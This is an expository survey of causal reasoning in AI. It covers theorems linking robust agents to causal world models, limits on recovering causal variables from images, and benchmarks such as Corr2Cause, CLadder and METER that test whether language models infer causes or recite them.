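The 2024 theorem left out agents whose decisions change the environment. Ceriscioli (2026) points out in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that this restricted the theorem to a very limited set of tasks. It covered classifying an image, for example, but not driving a car. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that the decision affects utility through the environment, as when a smart sprinkler earns its reward by making the grass wet.

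The extension requires assuming part of the causal model. In their earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the policies are optimal, and that we already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, we would have to know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and we would then discover how the month affects the chance of rain. But they show that a single robust agent can be enough to recover the rest of the model and then find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

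Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed a different assumption, requiring low regret only on average over a family of test goals instead of on every goal. The agent may also choose partly at random. Each test works like a bet. An agent that often picks the clearly worse side has high regret, so low average regret limits how often it can be wrong when one side is clearly better. We learn little from bets near 50:50, since either choice adds almost no regret.

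The same reasoning extends to agents that see only part of the state. If two histories call for opposite bets by a clear margin, and the tests include those bets often enough, the agent's memory must distinguish the two histories. Even perfect answers to yes-or-no bets don't generally reveal the probabilities behind them, because an agent would bet the same way at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi shows that offering the same bet against a range of known odds solves this problem, as varying q did in the exercise example.

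None of these results goes beyond the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered probabilities answer questions about what would happen after it, but not counterfactual questions. Nayebi's proof of this is similar to the earlier example of the old man who did not exercise. It compares two environments in which both possible next states are equally likely whatever the agent does. A different action would have led to the same state in the first environment, but to the opposite state in the second.

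### From the theorems to real systems

None of this shows that any existing system has a causal model. The theorems are conditional, and the 2024 theorem has the severe condition that the agent must achieve low regret under every mixture of interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a particular treatment. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The example is convincing, but it concerns only one shift, and a doctor who knows about this treatment may know little about others. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that is robust to fewer shifts has learned part of the causal model, but their theorems don't establish how much. Nayebi states explicitly that what an agent must know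 depends on its tasks, and that it need not make distinctions those tasks never test.

The view is therefore compatible with the claim that many language models recite causal facts. Several models in *Caliper* did worse when placeholders replaced the variable names, and a model with this weakness isn't reliable enough to justify inferring a causal model from its performance. If a model can only recite, the theorem implies that it will fail under some shifts, as defenders of the recital view also expect.

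The theorems also don't imply that training produces robust agents. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model. But they add that a simple reward signal may not be enough, and that no agent can learn a model that its data don't determine. Ceriscioli lists how different training methods affect causal knowledge as an open question.

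Outside the theorem's setting, an agent may also have to work out what has changed, which is sometimes impossible. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe a fair coin that begins to land heads three-quarters of the time. Somebody may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both changes produce the same proportion of heads, so the agent can't tell from the results which one occurred.

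The word "learned" can also suggest too much, because the policy oracle specifies which policy the agent ends up with under each shift but not how the agent arrived at it. If engineers retrain a network on new data after every shift, some of the causal information comes from those data and not from the original network. Only an agent that adapts without new data must have had the information before the shift.

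Even then, the theorems do not specify what form the information takes. Either an enormous table listing the best decision for every shift or a compact set of equations would satisfy them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues have a good reply to the suspicion that such theorems are empty. Under the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, even a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model. The newer procedure returns transition probabilities with a bound on the error, which nobody could extract from a policy that didn't depend on them. Richens and colleagues also note that a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so whatever one can recover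 from the policy must be present inside the network in some form. This gives researchers who examine networks internally a reason to expect to find this information in a sufficiently capable agent, though it doesn't tell them where to look.

They reply to the charge of idealisation that it will matter less as agents improve. The longer the goals an agent can reach, the more accurate its world model must be, however it was trained. If this is right, developers can't avoid the difficulty of modelling the world by training agents on reward alone. Richens and Everitt also see a safety benefit, since people could extract an understandable causal model from a robust agent that is otherwise a black box.

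That benefit is still far off. In the worst case, the running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's procedure grows exponentially with the number of variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations of values. Whoever extracts the model must also supply the utility function and the list of variables, and a camera image doesn't include such a list.

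## The view that causal variables cannot be recovered without special data or assumptions

Individual pixels in a camera image make poor causal variables. If somebody moves a ball across a table, thousands of pixels change at once, and a pixel that showed the ball now shows the table. To learn the scene's causal structure, a network must first identify variables such as the ball's position or a lamp's brightness, and then find any causal links between them. Researchers call this two-part task causal representation learning.

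In the usual mathematical setup, a structural causal model generates the values of a few latent variables, which are not measured directly. A mixing function then turns these values into measurements, as a camera turns positions and brightness into pixels. The learner receives only the measurements, not the causal model or the mixing function. The problem is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine the answer, apart from ambiguities such as the order of the variables. It is not identifiable from ordinary data without further assumptions.

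### Why photographs alone are not enough

Suppose that only two things vary between photographs of a table, the lamp's brightness L and the ball's position B. They are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in suitable units. Now define two new variables:

S = (L + B) / √2 and D = (L − B) / √2

S and D each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so S and D have the same joint distribution as L and B. If we plot L against B for many photographs, we get a round cloud of points. Using S and D instead turns the axes by 45 degrees, which doesn't change how the cloud looks.

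Anyone who knows S and D can work out L and B, and so reproduce every photograph. A network that encodes the photographs as S and D therefore fits them exactly as well as one that uses L and B, however many photographs there are. The two encodings differ when someone acts on the scene, because turning up the lamp changes L but not B, while it changes both S and D. To change S without changing D, one would have to turn up the lamp and move the ball by matching amounts.

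The rotation goes undetected only if the cloud is round. If L and B were uniformly distributed, the cloud would be a square, and a rotation would be visible. When the mixing function is linear, a method can therefore recover independent latent variables, as long as they aren't normally distributed. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this condition isn't enough if the mixing function can be anything. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible ways to scramble them so that every new variable depends on every old one, yet the joint distribution stays the same. A method that receives only the measurements can't tell whether the original variables or the scrambled ones produced them, so it must be wrong in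 at least one of those cases.

Locatello and colleagues thought the task could still be possible in practice, because real scenes have structure and a method may happen to prefer the right variables. To see whether existing methods did, they trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them, using six methods and seven image datasets. Random starting values and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good networks without knowing the true variables. The experiment is weak evidence about the networks of 2026 because it used small networks and simple images, but the theorem applies to networks of any size.

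### What restores identifiability

Interventions are the most direct remedy. Suppose the learner also receives a second batch of photographs, taken after someone fitted a brighter bulb. Between the batches, the distribution of L changes but that of B does not, whereas the distributions of S and D both change. A method that looks for variables that interventions change one at a time will therefore select L and B over S and D, even without a label identifying the lamp as what changed.

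Photographs of the same scene before and after a change are even more informative, because the learner can look for variables that stay constant within each pair. But such pairs are often unavailable. Squires, Seigal and colleagues point out in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) that unpaired data are more realistic in biology, where researchers typically compare a group of treated cells with an untreated group. A related approach uses different "views" of one scene, such as a photograph and a light sensor's reading, to recover the causes that the views share.

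*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several other options. In a video, each latent variable depends on earlier values in its own way, which can help to separate the variables. A label such as the time of day can also help to separate them if it shifts them in enough different ways. Another option is to assume sparsity, meaning that each latent variable affects only a few others or only a few of the measurements.

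Sparsity can sometimes replace special data. In an exam, for example, the latent variables might be skills and the measurements answers to questions. Squires and colleagues review earlier results showing that observational data are enough to recover the whole graph if the relations are linear, the noise is not normally distributed, and each skill has at least two questions that test only that skill. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) drops the linearity assumption but assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. Under the paper's conditions on which questions depend on which skills, the distribution of answers almost always determines the skills. Its procedure then recovers the graph between the skills up to Markov equivalence.

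### One intervention per variable

Squires and colleagues worked out exactly how many interventions the linear case requires. In this case, each latent variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, each measurement is a weighted sum of latent variables, and the learner knows none of the weights.

In their example, a latent variable B causes another latent variable A through the equation A = −B + noise. Two sensors read −2A + 2B and 2A − B. In a rival model, A and B have no effect on each other, and the sensors read −2A + 4B and 2A − 3B. All noise has variance 1. The table gives the variance of each sensor and their covariance. Its last row extends the published example.

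| | B causes A | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20, 13, −16 | 20, 13, −16 |
| Variance of B reduced to ¼ | 8, 6.25, −7 | 8, 6.25, −7 |
| A cut off from its causes | 8, 5, −6 | 20, 13, −16 |

The intervention on A distinguishes the two models, while passive observation and the intervention on B do not. Intervening on A cuts the arrow from B, which the rival model does not have. In the rival model, B alone contributes 16 to the first sensor's variance, so the variance could not fall below 16 even if the intervention also changed A's own noise.

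The general theorem concerns perfect interventions, which remove the influence of a variable's direct causes but may leave the variable random. If there are at least as many sensors as latent variables, one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with data from the undisturbed system, is enough to recover the graph and all the weights. In the worst case, intervening on every latent variable is also necessary, because different models can fit all the data if even one has no intervention. The worst case requires only one more intervention when the variables are observed only through a linear mixing function than when they are measured directly.

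A lucky choice of intervention target can give better results than the worst case. In the two-variable example, intervening on A alone is enough to reveal the causal arrow, though preliminary calculations suggest that it does not determine the weights. Weaker interventions, which change the influence of a variable's causes without removing it, reveal only which variables are upstream of which, not which causes are direct.

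The learner does not have to know which variable each intervention targeted. Squires and colleagues compare the inverse of the sensors' covariance matrix before and after each intervention. If the target has no causes, the difference has rank 1, meaning that it lies along a single direction. Otherwise it has rank 2. Their algorithm starts with the variables that have no causes and works downstream. The algorithm needs very precise estimates. In a partly simulated test based on gene activity in lung cancer cells, they used between one million and 100 million samples, whereas the real dataset contained 90,000 cells.

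Later theorems relax the assumptions. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) allows more latent variables than sensors. Its proof still requires only one perfect intervention per latent variable, but the noise must not be normally distributed. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) keep the linear causal model with normal noise but allow a nonlinear mixing function, which is much closer to how a camera works. They also assume an intervention on each latent variable.

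Even with ideal data, these theorems recover continuous variables only "up to permutation and scaling". Permutation means that the variables are recovered in no particular order and without names. Scaling means that their units and signs are arbitrary, and in more general models each variable may also be stretched unevenly. A learned variable could be the lamp's brightness, its negative or its cube. A network could therefore have the right graph, in which variable 3 causes variable 1, without its users knowing that variable 3 is the lamp. Zhang and colleagues note that a threshold on an arbitrary scale has no fixed meaning, which is one of their reasons for preferring discrete variables.

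There may also be more than one correct list of variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of an electrical circuit described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so a network that represents only temperature and current loses no information about the other two. Whether it should represent voltage separately depends on what somebody wants to do with the circuit.

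### A test with real light

Most researchers test their methods on synthetic data that satisfy their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a light tunnel, which is a chamber containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The latent variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A computer set all five according to a causal model that the researchers had chosen, so they knew the right answer.

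The task should have been easy by the standards of the field. A small network could imitate the camera's images closely, and a network that learned from labelled images could read off all five settings. The team tested one method from each of three families:

| Method | Extra data | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Interventions on each variable | 0.285 (mean correlation) | 0.891 |
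| Multiview | Images paired with sensor readings | Colours recovered, angles not | Much the same |
| CITRIS | Time series with known interventions | 0.092 (R²) | 0.120 |

The contrastive method is from Buchholz and colleagues. The mean correlation coefficient pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the strength of the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. For CITRIS, R² is the share of each true variable's variation that the corresponding learned variable predicts. CITRIS also mixed up the variables, since some learned variables predicted the wrong setting with an R² of about 0.6.

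The simulated images came from a program that replaced the tunnel and always produced the same image for the same settings. On these, the contrastive method did fairly well, with 2 wrong arrows in its graph. On the real images, it averaged 7.6 wrong arrows, and its five runs produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise. The method assumes that identical settings produce identical images, but the real lights flicker 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise that varies with the filter angles. This explanation is convincing because noise was the main difference between the two sets of images.

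The other two methods also failed on the simulated images, so real-world noise can't fully explain their failure. The multiview method recovered the colours even though different colours could give similar light-sensor readings, which violated one of its assumptions. It failed on the filter angles, where its assumptions held and the second view measured the angle almost directly. A network with the same architecture could extract the angles from the images when trained with labels. The failure on the angles therefore probably came from the training procedure rather than the identifiability theorem, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

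Nobody knows why CITRIS failed. The researchers left out a step that its inventors used to choose among trained networks, because that step requires the true values of the latent variables. The omission may have put CITRIS at a disadvantage, but someone applying CITRIS to a real problem would not have those values either. The researchers also checked their code on the kinds of synthetic data used in the original papers, and the inventors of the other two methods helped get those methods running.

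Because the researchers chose the causal model, the test checks assumptions about the mixing function, not about how causes work in nature. It also covers only one method per family. Still, a method that can't recover five settings in a closed box is unlikely to recover the causal variables in a street scene.

### Scores that mislead

Even the good result on simulated images is hard to interpret. Suppose a method should recover two independent variables with equal variance, X and Y, but learns the mixtures 2X + Y and X + 2Y instead. The correlation between each mixture and the variable it should match is 2/√5, or 0.89, which is about what the contrastive method scored on the simulated images. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, the same mixtures score 0.99. Causally related variables are usually correlated, so the mean correlation coefficient is especially unreliable in causal problems.

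Joshi and colleagues proved that this score approaches 1 as the true variables become more strongly correlated, even if the learned variables are still mixtures of them. They also tested the standard scores on artificial representations, for which they knew exactly what a perfect score should require. Pure noise had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.83 when there were only two samples per learned variable. A representation that had lost nine of ten variables got a perfect score on another common measure, DCI disentanglement. R² was the most robust against such false positives, but as researchers commonly compute it, it measures only whether the information is present, not whether the variables are separated.

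This casts more doubt on many reported successes than on the failures in the light tunnel. The errors can go either way, but the mean correlation coefficient is mostly too high when variables are correlated or samples are few, so a good result is unlikely to have scored only 0.285. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes an alternative score, which uses statistical tests to check whether each learned variable depends only on the causal variables it is meant to measure. Joshi and colleagues included this score in their wider comparison and concluded that no existing score is trustworthy in every setting.

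### From an identified model to real actions

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that even when a method identifies the latent variables and the graph, the model may still give wrong predictions about real actions, because "intervention" is a term inside the model and somebody has to decide which actions count as which interventions.

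They use cholesterol as an example. In a stylised model, a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise, where LDL and HDL are two types of cholesterol that vary independently and have equal variance. Someone who measures only total cholesterol will find that the score rises by half a point per unit on average. But raising LDL by one unit raises the score by 2, while raising HDL by one unit lowers it by 1. Both actions raise total cholesterol by one unit, so no model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease can predict both results.

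The difficulty can arise even with the right variables, so replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL would not necessarily remove it. Suppose a network has correctly learned L and B from photographs in which people changed the lamp or the ball, but never both. Somebody then fits a heavy new lamp, which shakes the table and moves the ball, although the network's model predicts that the ball stays put. We could say that the model is wrong, or that the person intervened on the ball as well as the lamp. If we always choose the second answer, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding rules for matching actions to interventions together lead to this circularity. Under one of these rules, an action counts as a certain intervention if its results look like that intervention in the model.

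The solution is to specify beforehand which actions are possible. If every possible action changes only one latent variable, the identified model predicts the actions' effects correctly, and so does every reordered or rescaled version of it. This assumption must hold for all possible actions, not only those in the training data. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion by a different argument. They show that two models can agree under every observed condition but disagree under a new one, and they derive the conditions under which the agreement extends to the new condition.

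This objection also applies to causal models that people build by hand. Scientists can usually build such models anyway because they share an understanding of what it means to change, for example, only the dose of a drug. The objection is more serious for an unnamed learned variable, because there is no shared understanding of what it would mean to change only "variable 3".

### Replies and later results

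Researchers in the field accept much of this criticism but draw different conclusions from it. Gamella and colleagues think the theory is already quite advanced and that turning it into reliable software now matters just as much. Li and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on causal constraints and neglected the training task, such as rebuilding an image or filling in its missing parts. In their experiments, the benefit of the same constraint depended strongly on the task, so a poor result may come from pairing a constraint with the wrong task. But they tested this on *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated images and videos, so their results can't show whether a better pairing would work with noisy images from a real camera.

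There has been some progress on real data. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to educational tests and found latent variables that matched recognised skills, although nobody knows the true graph between those skills. *CDFM* (2026) describes a network that does well on data from a light tunnel, but it is given the measured variables and only has to find which ones cause which.

### Networks trained on ordinary data

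The theory implies that a network can reproduce millions of images accurately without finding the objects and causes behind them, because S and D reproduce the photographs as well as L and B do. This undermines the common argument that such accuracy proves the network has found them. Whether the network learns the causal variables depends on its architecture, its training method and structure in the data that the theorem doesn't assume.

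Such networks may still find causal variables. Non-identifiability means that several answers fit the data, and training may favour the right one. Many networks also learn from more than still images. Video shows change over time, captions serve as labels, and a robot intervenes whenever it moves something. These sources resemble the extra data in the theorems but seldom meet the exact conditions. CITRIS, for example, requires a record of which variable was intervened on at each step, and ordinary video has no such record.

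A language model doesn't have to find variables such as altitude and temperature in pixels, because the people who wrote its training text have already chosen and named them. The theorems about robust agents are consistent with the impossibility result, since they imply that an agent can be robust only if its training data and built-in assumptions determine the causal model.

A network that mixes its variables can still contain causal information. If it encodes the photographs as S and D, a short calculation gives L and B, and a few labelled examples may be enough to learn that calculation. Such a network would be hard to interpret, and changing its representation of the lamp would mean adjusting more than one number, but it might still perform well. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that networks with better-separated variables needed fewer examples to learn new tasks, so ordinary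 training may do little to favour separating them.

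## Whether language models infer causes they could not have memorised

If language models only recite causal facts, they should fail on causal questions whose answers nobody has written down. To test this, researchers can replace real variables with letters or invented words, as the causal parrots paper did with "Quab", or ask about events from after the model's training data ended. But a model that has never seen a particular puzzle may have seen thousands generated by the same program, and questions about recent events stop being a fair test once a newer model trains on news of those events.

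### Corr2Cause

The best-known test that uses letters for variables is Corr2Cause, from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Each item comes from a causal graph with two to six variables. It states which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation. The correct answer is yes only if the relation holds in every graph that fits the statements (the Markov equivalence class). The items describe a "closed system", so there are no hidden common causes.

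One item has three variables. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The question is whether it follows that A directly causes C.

Since A and B are independent, no arrow joins them. A's correlation with C therefore can't come through B, so an arrow must join A and C. By the same reasoning, an arrow must join B and C. The two arrows can point in four combinations of directions:

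| Graph | A and B independent? | A directly causes C? |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | No | Yes |
| A ← C ← B | No | No |
| A ← C → B | No | No |
| A → C ← B | Yes | Yes |

Only the collider in the last row fits, and in it A directly causes C, so the answer is yes. Suppose instead that A and B correlate but become independent given C. Then the two chains and the fork fit, as in the fitness example. A causes C in only one of these three, so the answer would be no. With six variables, the statements average more than 400 tokens (words or parts of words), and changing a single clause can still reverse the answer.

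Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, and none did much better than chance. The scores are hard to interpret because only about 15% of the test items have the answer yes, so a program that always answers no gets 85% right. BERT, a small model from 2018, came close to doing this. It recognised under 2% of the valid relations and still got 82% of the items right. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) also notes this tendency to default to "no causation".

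Jin and colleagues therefore relied mainly on F1, which combines the share of a model's yes answers that are right with the share of true yeses it finds. A model that always answers no scores 0, and one that always answers yes, as one version of GPT-3 did, scores 0.26. GPT-4 scored 0.29, and the best model, a small one called BART, scored 0.33. GPT-4 never correctly recognised a direct cause. It accepted every valid claim about a common cause, but also most of the invalid ones.

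After training on some 200,000 of the benchmark's examples, a version of the small model RoBERTa scored 0.95. Its score fell to 0.55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 0.68 when they renamed A, B and C to Z, Y and X. The renaming also lowered GPT-2's score from 0.89 to 0.32. Neither change affects the correct answers, so the models had evidently picked up verbal clues, such as the phrase "a cause for", which was much more common in items with the answer no. Because each change removed only one kind of clue, the remaining scores don't show how much the models had learned about causal inference.

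### Reasoning models and smaller steps

The models of 2023 had to answer yes or no immediately. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 a prompt describing the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. It has four steps:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given other variables.
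2. Find the colliders.
3. Orient any other arrow whose reversal would create a loop or a new collider.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that remains.

o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65 when all four steps were in one prompt. When each step had its own prompt that included the previous step's result, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.80, without training on the benchmark.

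These results count against the view that models can only repeat particular causal facts, since 91% of o3-mini's yes answers were right even though the variables were labelled only with letters. Corr2Cause had been public for two years, so the models may have trained on some of its items. But that can't explain the gain from splitting up the prompt, because both conditions used the same model. The researchers supplied the method, so the experiment shows that the models can carry out causal discovery but doesn't show that they would use the right procedure unprompted.

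Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a mathematical account of why single-pass answers fail. As the number of variables d grows, the statements grow roughly with d², while the clause that decides the answer stays short. A right and a wrong answer then come with almost identical text. Suppose a model scores texts by a weighted sum of fixed features, and similar texts have similar features. Then the difference between the two scores is at most

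B × κ × √(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how little the texts differ. Since δ shrinks like 1/d², doubling the number of variables halves the largest possible difference.

This may help explain why larger puzzles are harder, but it doesn't prove that training can't work. The result assumes that training barely changes the network's internal features, which is often false, and a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 0.92 on the original items. The paper's main illustration is also wrong to require opposite answers for a chain and a fork with the same independences. The two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class, so the correct answer is no for any claim that is true of only one of them.

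Roy and Parbhoo address this by asking the model smaller questions, such as whether C would change under do(A). A separate program keeps a list of candidate graphs and updates their probabilities after each answer, assuming the model is right 90% of the time. If four graphs start out equally likely and only one agrees with the model's answer, that graph's probability rises from 25% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 75%. With this procedure, GLM-5.1's score rose from 0.34 to 0.93, and the much older LLaMA-7B's rose from 0.27 to 0.73.

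The questions that Roy and Parbhoo call interventional involve no interventions. The model sees only the original statements, and where these leave an arrow's direction open, it can only guess what do(A) would change. The gain therefore probably comes from dividing the problem into smaller parts, as in the 2025 experiment. The exact numbers are also doubtful, since the paper reports two accuracies for the same GLM-5.1 setup, 97.1% and 94.1%. A further test with 7 to 24 variables is uninformative because the correct answer to all 18,000 items is no. GLM-5.1 scored 83%, below the 100% that a program would get by always answering no.

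### CLadder and its shortcuts

Corr2Cause tests only whether a model can infer a graph. CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, supplies the graph and includes questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each CLadder item combines a graph of yes-or-no variables with a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that puts the item into ordinary English. Some versions use nonsense words or causal relations that contradict common sense.

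*CRAwDAD* (2025) illustrates the three levels with questions about coffee and test scores. To turn these into a worked item, suppose that half of a group of students are tired before an exam. Tiredness affects both coffee drinking and scores, and coffee also affects scores:

| | Drink coffee | Score well with coffee | Score well without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Rested | 10% | 80% | 60% |

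The observational question is whether coffee drinkers are more likely to score well. They are less likely to, because most of them are tired. Their chance of scoring well is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 53%, compared with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 58% for people who don't drink coffee.

The interventional question is whether making students drink coffee would help them score well. It would, because 65% would score well if everyone drank it (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), compared with 50% if nobody did (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6).

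One counterfactual question is whether the students who drank coffee would have done worse without it. They would have, because their chance would have been 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% instead of 53%.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol on 9,866 newly generated CLadder questions. The earliest models had scored slightly above chance, but recent reasoning models regularly score over 90%. Clarke and colleagues doubt that the high scores are due to causal reasoning, because they found shortcuts in the questions. A model can answer many interventional questions by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". In the coffee example, comparing 50% with 40% for tired students gives the right answer without the other numbers or the graph.

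A fairer question would make this shortcut fail. If coffee lowered tired students' chances from 50% to 40%, it could still raise students' chances overall, from 55% to 60%, but comparing the first two numbers would give the opposite answer. Such questions are rare in CLadder. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier that does no causal reasoning, got 87% right after training on superficial features of the questions.

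Leading models may have learned the same patterns, because copies of CLadder are widely available online. Clarke and colleagues mention that other researchers saw o4-mini produce CLadder-style output unprompted. Four smaller models that had probably not seen the benchmark scored between 52% and 64% before training on 16,000 examples and over 94% afterwards.

When Clarke and colleagues also removed the graph and the background description from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 points. They take this as evidence against causal reasoning. But someone answering the coffee question without the graph would still sensibly guess that coffee helps. The result mainly shows that the questions rarely require the graph, not that models would ignore it if a question did require it.

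Their tests of single words are stronger evidence of unreliability. GPT-5.2 answered one item correctly in all 100 attempts, but was almost always wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical item correctly only 8% of the time. A faulty answer key could explain the 8% score, but not why deleting one unimportant word changed the model's answer to the first item.

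If models' skill at CLadder were general, they should also do well on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. The leading models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, which is chance. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. CounterBench must therefore also contain patterns that help predict the answers, and the models neither used these patterns nor reached the answers by reasoning. This is the best recent evidence that high CLadder scores overstate what models can do. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping future question generators private or, failing that, always comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same data.

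Even if CLadder had no shortcuts, it would test only part of causal reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such benchmarks provide all the necessary information and measure whether a model carries out the inference correctly. But a doctor who reads that coffee drinkers have more heart attacks has to think of smoking as a possible confounder before having a causal graph to work from.

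### Fresh news and unfamiliar causes

Tests based on ordinary text are closer to this kind of judgement, but recall is harder to rule out. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote CausalProbe-2024, a set of multiple-choice questions about news published after January 1, 2024. The news was more recent than the training data of the four models they tested, LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. All four did significantly worse on CausalProbe-2024 than on older benchmarks. On the hard version, Claude 3 Opus scored under 70% and LLaMA 2 about 50%.

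Chi and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve causal knowledge and don't truly reason. They argue that news uses everyday language, so the drop must come mainly from the newness of the material. But the hard questions also include misleading causal claims, which would make them harder even for a model that had read the news. Isolating the effect of newness would require equally difficult questions about older events.

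Chi and colleagues also argue that models trained to predict the next word learn the order of words rather than the order of causes. For example, a sentence may mention a school closure before the rain that caused it. Word order can mislead a network, but one that reads the whole sentence before answering isn't limited to that order. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and news from early 2024 is no longer new to current models.

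Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, used a different method to exclude recall. They took pairs of events from existing texts and, without showing the texts, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model whether one event would cause the other. They kept a pair only if all three models answered no, so that answering the final questions would require the text. Each of the 4,145 texts comes with three questions. For example, the questions about a report on a heart patient ask what blocked the blood supply, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

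| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Guessing would score 20%, since each question had five options. The models were almost as good as people at finding a cause in a text, but much worse at working out what would follow from a change. On the first task, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 64%, but from 4 billion parameters upwards, size made almost no difference to the score. On the other two tasks, larger models kept doing much better. Including a few worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%.

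Weak causal reasoning may not explain the whole gap. When Gemini 3 Flash got a counterfactual question wrong, it had usually chosen an option that the text didn't support, and only 7% of these errors reversed cause and effect. A model that draws on general medical knowledge may pick a plausible outcome that the text never mentions, which counts as an error in METER. The filter also selected pairs that GPT-5 had misjudged without the text, which puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage compared with people. Faulty answer keys are a less likely explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers to the intervention and counterfactual questions, but human annotators edited and filtered them with substantial agreement, and people got over 90% of these questions right.

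### What would have happened

Counterfactual questions can also exclude recall by asking about a situation that contradicts the facts. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, asked models whether numbers were divisible by 6, then asked again supposing that each number was divisible by 3. The number 10 is not divisible by 6, but it is even, so it would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the direct questions almost perfectly but got over 25% of the counterfactual ones wrong. GPT-4, the next generation, made few errors on either.

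Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, test whether a model can undo a change. The model answers a question, answers it again with one detail changed, and then answers a third time after a second change restores the original question. The first and third answers should match, even if both are wrong. On school mathematics problems, most of the small open models they tested were right more often than they were consistent, while on short computer programs the reverse was usually true. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model could handle a variation on the same problem. Consistency is also imperfect evidence, because the model can see its first answer and may copy it.

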